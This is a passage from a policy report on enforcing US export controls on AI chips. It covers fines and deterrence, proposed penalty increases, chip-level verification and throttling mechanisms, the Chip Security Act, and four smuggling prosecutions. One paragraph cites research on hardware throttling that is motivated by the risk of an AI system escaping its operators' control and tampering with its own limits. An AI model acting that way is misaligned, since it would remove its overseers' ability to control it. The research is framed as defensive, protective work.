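For a legitimate dealer, a denial order can cost more than either fine. Other companies cannot legally take part in export transactions under the EAR with the dealer, so it loses suppliers as well as customers. A temporary denial order is partly a proactive tool, since BIS can issue one before a case is decided and without first hearing the company's side.

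### What the government must prove

Civil liability for an unlicensed export is strict, so BIS has to show that the export took place and needed a licence, but not that the exporter knew this or was careless. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted strict liability for civil penalties under an earlier export-control statute. BIS therefore doesn't have to find evidence of a company's intentions, which may be held in another country. Strict liability is hard on companies that make honest mistakes, particularly if they get little help understanding the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) observes that government-led training and outreach has slowed while penalties have risen. However, BIS can take an honest mistake into account when it sets the fine.

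If a seller ships lawfully and the buyer later diverts the chips, the seller's liability usually depends on knowledge. The EAR forbid anyone to sell, transport, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. This rule can apply to banks and freight companies as well as chip dealers. Officials can infer that a company knew if it ignored facts it had or avoided learning others. Carlson and Huneke (2025) report in *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* that BIS has been emphasising a broader interpretation of "knowledge", which allows it to bring more cases.

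A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A supplier that overlooked warning signs might therefore owe a large civil fine while its executives face no criminal charge.

Companies that report their own violations can expect more lenient treatment. Under BIS's 2024 guidelines, the starting point for the fine in an egregious case is up to the legal maximum, or up to half the maximum if the company reported the violation itself. For less serious cases, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* describes an earlier BIS policy of offering to settle without a fine if the company improved its training and compliance.

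Becker's reasoning shows why the size of the discount matters. Suppose a company discovers an old violation that carries a fine of $20 million, or $10 million if it confesses. If it cares only about fines, it should confess only if it thinks the chance of punishment exceeds 50%. If confessing removed the fine entirely, it would have a reason to confess at any chance above zero. Leniency therefore works better for honest mistakes than for serious diversion, unless investigators already seem close to the truth or silence would also risk a denial order or prosecution.

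### The proposal to raise the ceilings

Peters told the subcommittee that current fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He contrasted the fixed sum of about $374,000 with the penalty of up to about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction under the arms-export rules. Representative Keith Self had already introduced the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, named after the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Self's office, in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control Laws* (2025), the bill would raise the fixed sum in the statute from $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) to $1.2 million, and the alternative ceiling from twice the value of the transaction to four times.

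The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). Senators introduced a matching bill on 24 June, and it went to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026). In December, Congress moved towards passing other export controls through the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names three measures in the House's final version, and the penalty increase is not among them.

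For large chip deals, the higher multiple would matter more than the $1.2 million fixed sum, because the fixed sum would exceed four times the value only for transactions below $300,000, the price of ten H100s. The fixed sum would matter more to someone mailing a few chips at a time, whose maximum fine for a single $30,000 chip would rise from $374,474 to $1.2 million.

Raising the maximum fine also does not oblige BIS to impose it. If BIS settled for half the maximum in the smuggling example, the chance of punishment needed for deterrence would be 30% under the present maximum and 15% under the proposed one. A smaller but more predictable fine might deter more violations than a higher maximum that BIS rarely used.

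### Low chances of punishment

Nobody can yet say whether a chip smuggler's chance of being punished is nearer 1% or 15%, because the number of smuggled chips is unknown. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not or would not tell Congress how many of the company's chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies. Without a total, even a complete list of convictions would not show what share of smugglers escape punishment.

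Supporters of heavy penalties reply that a few high-profile cases can change how companies see the risk. The Export Compliance Training Institute, which published Carlson and Huneke's article, draws a parallel with US law against bribing foreign officials, where companies invested heavily in compliance only after penalties rose sharply, including a $1.6 billion settlement by the German manufacturer Siemens in 2008. If chip suppliers reacted similarly, they would examine more of their customers and could notice more diversions, so heavier penalties could raise *p* as well as *f*. Matthew Axelrod, who led export enforcement at BIS before Peters, hoped for something similar. He said that BIS "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

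Siemens was a famous company with assets and customers around the world, so it is a good parallel for Nvidia or a large server maker, but a poor one for a smuggler working through a three-month-old company.

A smuggler may also be able to pass the cost of a higher fine to the buyer. At a 10% chance of punishment, a fine of four times the shipment's value would turn the smuggler's expected profit of $1 million on a $10 million shipment into an expected loss of $1 million. The buyer could offset that loss by paying about $1 million more. A university laboratory might give up at that price, but a leading AI developer or a military agency probably would not. Penalties at this level would work as a tax on smuggling, reducing the number of chips a buyer can afford without cutting off wealthy buyers.

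### Offenders who cannot pay or are out of reach

A large chip buyer may start with little money. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that the Singapore company Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, and later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips with borrowed money. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips to China, which it denies. If it had diverted $1 billion of chips, the maximum civil penalty would be $2 billion, about 60 times its assets at the end of 2023.

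Forfeiture can reduce this problem. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the government can take the smuggler's $3 million profit as well as the $2 million in other assets. The smuggler would then lose $5 million if punished, so a 60% chance of punishment would be enough to deter him. Few agencies, however, could catch and punish that share of smugglers. Forfeiting the chips themselves does more, because the buyer loses them too.

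A prison sentence adds to the total penalty, and Becker measures it in money as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on freedom. If five years in prison is as bad for the smuggler as losing another $5 million, the total penalty rises to $10 million and the required chance of punishment falls to 30%. Prison is expensive for the state, so Becker preferred fines where offenders can pay them. The expense is easy to justify when the smuggler is poor and the buyer is rich.

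Arresting violators is the harder problem, because a broker who lives in China can ignore an American indictment as long as they avoid countries that would extradite them. A denial order still has some effect, because it cuts the broker's company off from lawful suppliers. But the broker can register another company, and investigators may need months to connect the two.

Supplier liability avoids some of these difficulties by threatening companies the US can reach, such as chip designers and server makers. Huang testified that he had not known at the time about any diversion by Megaspeed, and that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. Investigators have not yet determined what Nvidia knew, and McGuire thinks significant questions remain about whether it ignored warning signs. In November 2023, for example, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four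 days after a change of ownership, when it had no customers and no experience running a data centre.

The same case shows why liability would have to cover the whole supply chain. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A rule that covered only the designer's own sales would leave that route open. If Nvidia were liable for every later resale, it might refuse small or unfamiliar buyers with lawful plans. Those buyers would face something like a private licensing system, with no published criteria and no right of appeal.

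### Harm larger than any fine

A fine can deter a smuggler even if it is smaller than the harm, because the smuggler compares the expected penalty with the gain from smuggling. If that gain is $3 million, a $20 million fine deters at a 15% chance of punishment, whether the diverted shipment would cause $1 billion or $100 billion of damage to national security. This is the best reply to the complaint that no company could pay for the consequences of a dangerous AI system.

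The case for punishing violations after they are detected is less convincing when the supplier is careless. As Shavell predicts in his comparison of regulation and liability, such a supplier will spend too little on checks if its assets or the maximum legal penalty limit its possible loss to a small part of the harm.

Becker's approach accepts some offences because preventing the last few would cost more than the harm they do. That is reasonable for small leaks, such as a few hundred H100s scattered among Chinese universities, which may not justify a large increase in policing. But Becker also assumed that each further offence tends to do more harm than the one before, and with AI chips the harm could rise steeply if many shipments end up in one large cluster. This adds to the case for licensing large orders and relying more on penalties for small ones.

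### When regulation and liability complement each other

Economists had generally treated regulation in advance and liability afterwards as substitutes. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) studied a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the law required. They found that uncertainty makes relying on negligence liability alone inefficient, and that regulation in advance can correct this.

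An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. A chip supplier can run basic checks on a buyer for $1 million or thorough checks for $4 million. Either way, it faces a 50% chance of a court case, with a $10 million penalty if the court finds the checks inadequate. If courts always accept thorough checks and never accept basic ones, thorough checks save the supplier an expected $5 million for an extra $3 million, so it runs them. Now suppose the court is unpredictable, with a 40% chance of accepting basic checks and a 30% chance of rejecting thorough ones. Thorough checks then cut the expected penalty only from $3 million to $1.5 million, so the supplier chooses basic ones. A regulator could correct this by requiring thorough checks before the sale.

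Kolstad and colleagues also found that, when liability and regulation are combined, the regulator should require less care than it would under regulation alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, added a premise needed to complete the proof. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, find that combining the two may also be best when compensation cannot fully repair the harm and potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk.

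Kolstad and colleagues' result does not fit an exporter who ships without a required licence, because that exporter is liable however much care it took. The result fits a supplier better if its liability depends on "knowledge", since the supplier has to guess which warning signs officials will later expect it to have noticed. BIS could reduce this guesswork by specifying some checks before large sales. The checks could be lighter than under licensing alone, because a supplier that completed them but ignored other evidence of diversion would still face a penalty.

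## The case for building enforcement into the chips

Supporters of hardware enforcement want chips whose location can be verified, or that stop working properly without current approval. This would reduce reliance on licences and fines, since a buyer can lie on a licence application and a smuggler abroad can ignore a fine. The idea is most attractive after export, when BIS can no longer refuse the shipment and may have lost track of it. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Dorsey (2026) complains of the chips that "we have no idea where they go".

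Some of the necessary technology is already in the H100. Nvidia builds secret cryptographic keys into each chip during manufacture, and the chip checks that its firmware (built-in control software) has a valid signature before running it. The chip can use a key to prove its identity to a remote computer, a process called attestation. Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers who share machines, not to enforce export rules.

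The proposals differ widely in how close they are to use. Ansari rates them on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that mechanisms built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. If work started now, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Location checks in software could come much sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes them among measures that would take about a year.

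| Mechanism | Effect on a violation | Ansari's rating | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Detects it | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | About 1 year in software |
| Renewable licence | Prevents use without current approval | Near-term with existing security features; requires R&D to withstand determined attackers | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread |
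| Cluster limit | Prevents unapproved large clusters | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | Uncertain, as no such chip exists |
| Remote disabling or throttling | Stops or slows further use, and penalises the owner | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Same as for a renewable licence |

### Checking location by signal delay

In a delay-based location check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Another device cannot produce the signature without the key.

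The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so

*maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply after 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and longer in practice because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

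A slow reply is harder to interpret. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, or in the next building on a congested network. Regulators therefore need landmark servers close enough to data centres for lawfully placed chips to pass easily. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of these servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

They also warn that smugglers could manipulate the route a signal takes, or take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. Although no signal can travel faster than light, a smuggler can exploit a time limit that regulators have set generously to allow for slow networks.

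The checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the higher figure being the price of about 420 H100s. But Ansari, relying on the same study by Brass and Aarne, puts the total at under $1 million over several years.

Location checks could also expose fake servers of the kind that have fooled human inspectors. US prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and set up non-working replicas with copied serial numbers in their place. A replica with no working chip could not sign the landmark's message.

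However, a chip can reply only once somebody has installed it and connected it to a network, so the check cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship. If BIS kept a register of where each chip should be, a chip that never replied would give investigators a reason to question the buyer. They would still have to find the chip and prove who diverted it.

Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on a version that measures delays to its own servers. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)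 notes that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. An optional tool is unlikely to catch smugglers, who can leave it off.

### Licences that a chip must renew

A renewable licence is a digital permit that expires. Ansari describes a detailed design by Petrie, in which the chip produces a random number and a licensing authority signs it. The chip checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which falls with each computation. If the allowance runs out, its circuits introduce faults that make the chip useless. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

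Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, so that defeating one would not disable the others. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

Ansari compares this with two other designs. One puts a single supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but may slow the chip, because all data entering or leaving must pass through it. The other adapts counters that the H100 already uses to track its operations, which would be the cheapest option but also the easiest to defeat, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging.

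An expired licence could slow the chip instead of stopping it completely. A scheme from RAND would reduce it to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to complete 10²⁵ operations instead of 29 days. Intel already uses a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

The main advantage of a renewable licence is that it takes effect even if officials never discover a violation. A diverted chip would otherwise keep working until somebody found it, but a chip with an expiring licence stops working unless somebody renews the licence. Disconnecting the chip from the internet doesn't prevent this.

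A smuggler might still renew the licence in the original buyer's name, so the authority could require a location check before every renewal, which Brass and Aarne call "region locking".

A 90-day licence would leave time for the whole 29-day run, whereas a 7-day licence would expire about a quarter of the way through. But if licences lasted only 7 days, a long failure at the licensing authority could also halt lawful data centres.

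### Limits on linking chips

Chips training a large model together must exchange results constantly, and cluster limits would slow that exchange. Ansari describes a proposal from a BIS request for comment that would let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group, or "pod", but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with chips outside it. A company could then buy many small pods but could not combine them into one powerful cluster.

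Suppose chips training a model have to exchange 200 gigabytes of updates after each step. This takes about a fifth of a second at 900 gigabytes per second, the H100's top rate for communicating with nearby chips, but more than three minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. If the computation in each step takes a few seconds, the chips spend nearly all their time waiting at the slower rate.

Newer training methods weaken the limit by exchanging updates less often. The separate sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the three-minute exchange would take up only about 8% of the time. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) over ordinary internet connections. According to research Ansari cites, it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models, but their progress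 makes cluster limits the least promising of the four mechanisms. Nobody has yet worked out a speed that would block the largest training runs while still allowing ordinary scientific computing.

### Remote disabling and throttling

Remote disabling lets an authority act against particular chips after it finds a violation. It can refuse to renew their licence or send a command to shut them down. A command works faster, but the owner may be able to block it by disconnecting the chips. Either method could disable chips in a Shenzhen data centre, where US officials cannot seize them.

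Disabling chips also penalises their owner without a court having to collect a fine. The owner of 10,000 disabled H100s would lose equipment worth about $300 million. The smuggler who supplied them would already have been paid, but later buyers would offer less. A buyer who saw a 50% chance that the chips would stop working soon after delivery would value them at only about half as much. In Becker's terms, this reduces the smuggler's gain, so a smaller fine or a lower chance of punishment is enough to deter smuggling.

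A complete shutdown also stops any lawful work on the same chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) instead proposes slowing chips by adjustable amounts. Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University simulated an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, running calculations typical of language models. They then restricted parts of the chip's memory system, which supplies data to its processing units.

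Different restrictions slowed different stages of the work. When the simulation cut a shared store of data called the L2 cache to an eighth of its size, the chip processed prompts up to 80% more slowly but generated answers at almost the same speed. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of generation by 80% but had little effect on prompt processing. The added circuits would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond.

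Ma and Forzani's main concern is an AI system that escapes its operators' control, so they want the throttle to be out of reach of any software the system can alter. They tested the chip while it ran finished models, not while it trained them, and a separate mechanism would have to decide when to slow the chip. Their work suggests that a graduated penalty for breaking compute restrictions would need little extra hardware. A regulator would still have to identify the offending chip and get a valid command to it. An 80% reduction is also much weaker than RAND's fallback to 1%, because a buyer could make up for it with five times as many chips.

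### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) credits the indictment with giving the bill new urgency. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military.

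*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the package's negotiated text on 8 December. The next day The Business Times reported that the House's final version included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

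Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is Representative Bill Huizenga's version for the defence package and shows what the sponsors wanted in June, before the final negotiations. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms and a year to require them on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited destination. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

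The Act's immediate purpose is detection, and despite its name, it might not require any new feature in the chip. Huizenga's text allows several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including location checks through landmark servers, periodic audits, and declarations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (blocking use outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

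*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, objects to the slow timetable in the committee's March version of the bill. That version allows a year for the first requirement, up from 180 days in the original. Stronger mechanisms could now take about four years, and Commerce would be free not to require them. But the deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

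In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's account of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The H100 prototype is strong evidence that software location checks are feasible, but it does not show how well they would work against smugglers on a large scale.

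### Attacks on the hardware

A chip's owner can spend months looking for ways around its restrictions. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look mainly for software flaws, while better-funded groups could also attack the hardware. Governments have specialised laboratories that could alter individual chips. Past experience is not encouraging, since researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, a protected area that Intel built into its processors. Petrie's small security blocks may also need more transistors than planned once designers add defences against physical attack.

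Ansari replies that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Defeating it should cost commercial offenders more than complying, and it should leave evidence if a government tampers with its own chips, as a broken seal does in a nuclear inspection. If altering an H100 costs $15,000 in laboratory time, a 10,000-chip cluster would cost an extra $150 million, or 50% more.

This argument holds better for physical attacks than for software flaws. A laboratory has to alter chips one at a time, but someone who finds a software flaw may be able to use it on every chip of the same model. A government could also compromise an entire production run by secretly changing the design at the factory. A wealthy buyer might pay the extra 50% anyway.

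Strong restrictions also put lawful owners at risk. If criminals or a hostile government obtained the authority's signing keys, they might be able to disable chips worldwide. Location checks carry less of this risk, because a false result would lead to an investigation rather than an immediate shutdown.

### Foreign control and buyers' trust

A Malaysian bank that depends on remotely licensed chips would give the US government power over its computers. The US government might use that power in a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disabling. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and often serves as a model for AI agreements, cannot switch off a reactor.

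Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. A unanimity rule would let one government protect its own smugglers, so a majority rule seems more useful for enforcement, though it would give less reassurance to a country that expected to be outvoted. Nobody has produced a detailed design, and it is unclear what should happen if a government fails to respond.

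Buyers may distrust even limited tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Customers who believe such allegations have a reason to choose Chinese chips. Huizenga's text allows for this risk to sales by letting Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

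Supporters think that verification could increase exports. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) argues that it could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. A Malaysian cloud company that now needs a licence might accept location checks in exchange for quicker approval. The checks would be much less attractive if the chip also had a remote off-switch, or if the Commerce Department added them without relaxing its controls.

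### Chips without the new features

Hardware restrictions cannot be added to chips that buyers already own. Nvidia could offer location checks for existing H100s through a firmware update, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it. The old chips will not break down soon either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators had to replace only about 0.45% a year.

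Proponents can reply that the old chips will matter less as newer ones replace them in the largest clusters. If the world's total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the required features, chips without them would provide only a sixteenth of the total after four years. That would help preserve an advantage over China, but it would do less to stop someone from training a particular dangerous model, because a large enough cluster of old H100s would still be sufficient.

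The United States also cannot put these features into chips that China designs and makes itself. Ansari warns that hardware enforcement may take about as long to develop and spread as a few companies' dominance of advanced chipmaking will last. If Chinese manufacturers catch up first, American rules could control the chips sold to law-abiding customers while the buyers of most concern use other suppliers.

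## How much smuggling is caught: chip seizures and prosecutions

Chips cannot yet enforce restrictions themselves, so officials who miss a diversion at the licensing stage have to find and seize the chips. In the four main US cases, announced between November 2025 and October 2026, prosecutors described nearly $3 billion of AI hardware that the defendants had allegedly bought, shipped or tried to ship. They announced seizures of a little over $50 million in goods and cash, less than 2% of that sum. This percentage is not the rate at which officials catch smugglers, because it leaves out every scheme they never found, but the cases do put some limits on that rate.

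### How a seizure proceeds

Federal law lets customs officers and BIS agents seize goods if they have probable cause to believe that someone is illegally exporting them or intends to. Probable cause is a reasonable belief based on facts, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Officers can open cargo at the border without a warrant, but they generally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a private warehouse. Once the chips are in another country, US officials have to ask its government to act.

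Officers often detain a shipment while they work out what the chips are, who is due to receive them and whether the exporter needed a licence. If they are satisfied, they release the shipment. Otherwise they seize the chips, put them in secure storage and record the serial numbers, which prosecutors can use to link each chip to a particular sale.

Under the general law on civil forfeiture, the government then usually has 60 days to notify anyone who seems to have an interest in the chips. The owner has at least 35 days from the date of the letter to file a claim. Once a claim is filed, the government has 90 days to start a court case or return the goods. Seizures under the customs laws follow separate rules that are more favourable to the government.

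If nobody files a claim, the agency can complete a civil forfeiture without a court, but generally only for goods worth up to $500,000. At $30,000 each, 17 H100s would exceed that limit, so larger chip forfeitures go before a judge. The government normally has to prove that the goods are more likely than not subject to forfeiture. Under the customs laws, it only has to show probable cause, and the owner must then prove that the goods should be returned. The owner of a shell company might not try to recover them, since that would mean explaining the purchase to a court.

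Criminal forfeiture takes longer because it depends on a conviction. Prosecutors give notice in the indictment that they want the property, and after a conviction the court decides whether it is sufficiently connected to the crime. Others with a claim to the property, such as a lender, then have 30 days to come forward. The court can also order the defendant to give up the proceeds of the crime, and can often take other property of equal value if the proceeds are gone.

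Once the government owns the chips, it can sell, use or destroy them. A buyer who keeps them in the United States needs no export licence. Chips can lose much of their value while prosecutors hold them as evidence. This costs the government money but does not help the smuggler's customer.

A seizure is also a penalty, even if prosecutors never charge anyone. In the earlier example, a smuggler makes $3 million by diverting a $10 million shipment. If officials seize the shipment, the smuggler loses the $10 million paid for it, so smuggling stops being profitable once officials seize about 23% of shipments, even without fines. A buyer who paid in advance bears the loss instead.

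### Four American cases

The table lists the four cases in the order in which prosecutors announced them.

| Case | Value alleged | Value seized | First shipment to charges | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | About $3.9 million | 50 H200s, worth perhaps $1.2 million | About 13 months | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Over $50 million in goods and cash | About 1 year | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
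| Super Micro and Megaspeed | About $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million reached China | None announced | Up to 2½ years | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two fugitives |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million | None announced | About 3 years | Owner arrested |

A guilty plea becomes a conviction once a judge accepts it, but only for the defendant who entered it. The claims against everyone else in the table remain allegations. In all four cases, prosecutors say the defendants concealed where the hardware was going.

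#### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper produced the largest announced seizure. According to the Justice Department's December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the purchases, so the buyers may have borne part of the loss from the seizures.

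The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents. Hsu initially agreed to buy about 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, which prosecutors have not accused of taking part. The first deal, for $10.8 million, covered 60 circuit boards that each hold up to eight H100s. The boards left North Carolina in November 2024 and reached Hong Kong with little difficulty.

The second deal was for 2,400 chips at $55.6 million. In February 2025 BIS agents detained the first part of that order at Atlanta, about three months after the first shipment had left the country. Hsu then switched to warehouses around New York. Investigators identified five consignments sent to these warehouses, and say the smugglers exported chips from there to Canada, probably on their way to China.

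In May 2025 BIS received a tip about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Agents removed them so quietly that the smugglers apparently believed thieves had taken them. Someone connected with the buyer offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom, and an associate paid it into a government-controlled account. When the group arrived with three lorries to collect the chips, agents detained the goods.

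The $50 million in seizures is about 31% of the $160 million, but the other 69% did not necessarily reach China. The $160 million includes attempts, and the $50 million includes cash. Some of the pallets sent to New Jersey came from a different seller, in Massachusetts. If only the first shipment got through, about 7% of the chips by value reached the buyers. The true share is probably higher because of the exports to Canada.

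Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, whom they accuse of running the warehouse operation, and Benlin Yuan, whom they accuse of organising the inspection of the chips before the ransom payment. Both have pleaded not guilty. Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities, according to the local Texas outlet Covering Katy News, and could receive a shorter sentence for it.

#### The Florida case

The Florida case is much smaller. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, using a property company in Tampa as the buyer. Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving 50 H200s and the other involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.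 The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s. Tom's Hardware valued the smuggled equipment at $3.89 million.

Officials stopped a larger share of the computing power than of the chips. If each supercomputer held eight H100s, a common number for a server, officials would have stopped 130 of 530 chips, or 25%. They would have stopped about half of the total TPP, because the A100, an older model, has a TPP of 4,992, less than a third of an H100's or H200's.

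#### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. They say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $510 million figure is better evidence of how much hardware reached China, though it covers only a few weeks.

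On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers. The department also says one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

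Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, while Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025 (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). The new charges came a week after Jensen Huang told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. If prosecutors prove their claims, Megaspeed will be an example of a company that grew very large before the government acted, although US authorities had been investigating it since 2024.

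Sun is the only defendant in the case to have admitted guilt. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts in October, and that prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang and Shao are fugitives.

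#### Earthmade

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on three counts. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) alleges that he smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China. An FBI official also alleged that he had sold them to the Chinese government. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) names the company as Earthmade Computer and dates the unlicensed shipments to 2023 and 2024.

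The arrest therefore came at least 21 months after the last alleged shipment. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which cost about as much, needed 29 days for a large training run. Lui's alleged customers would have had ample time to train a large model before anybody was in court, though they may have spread their servers over many sites or used them for something else.

### Prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore

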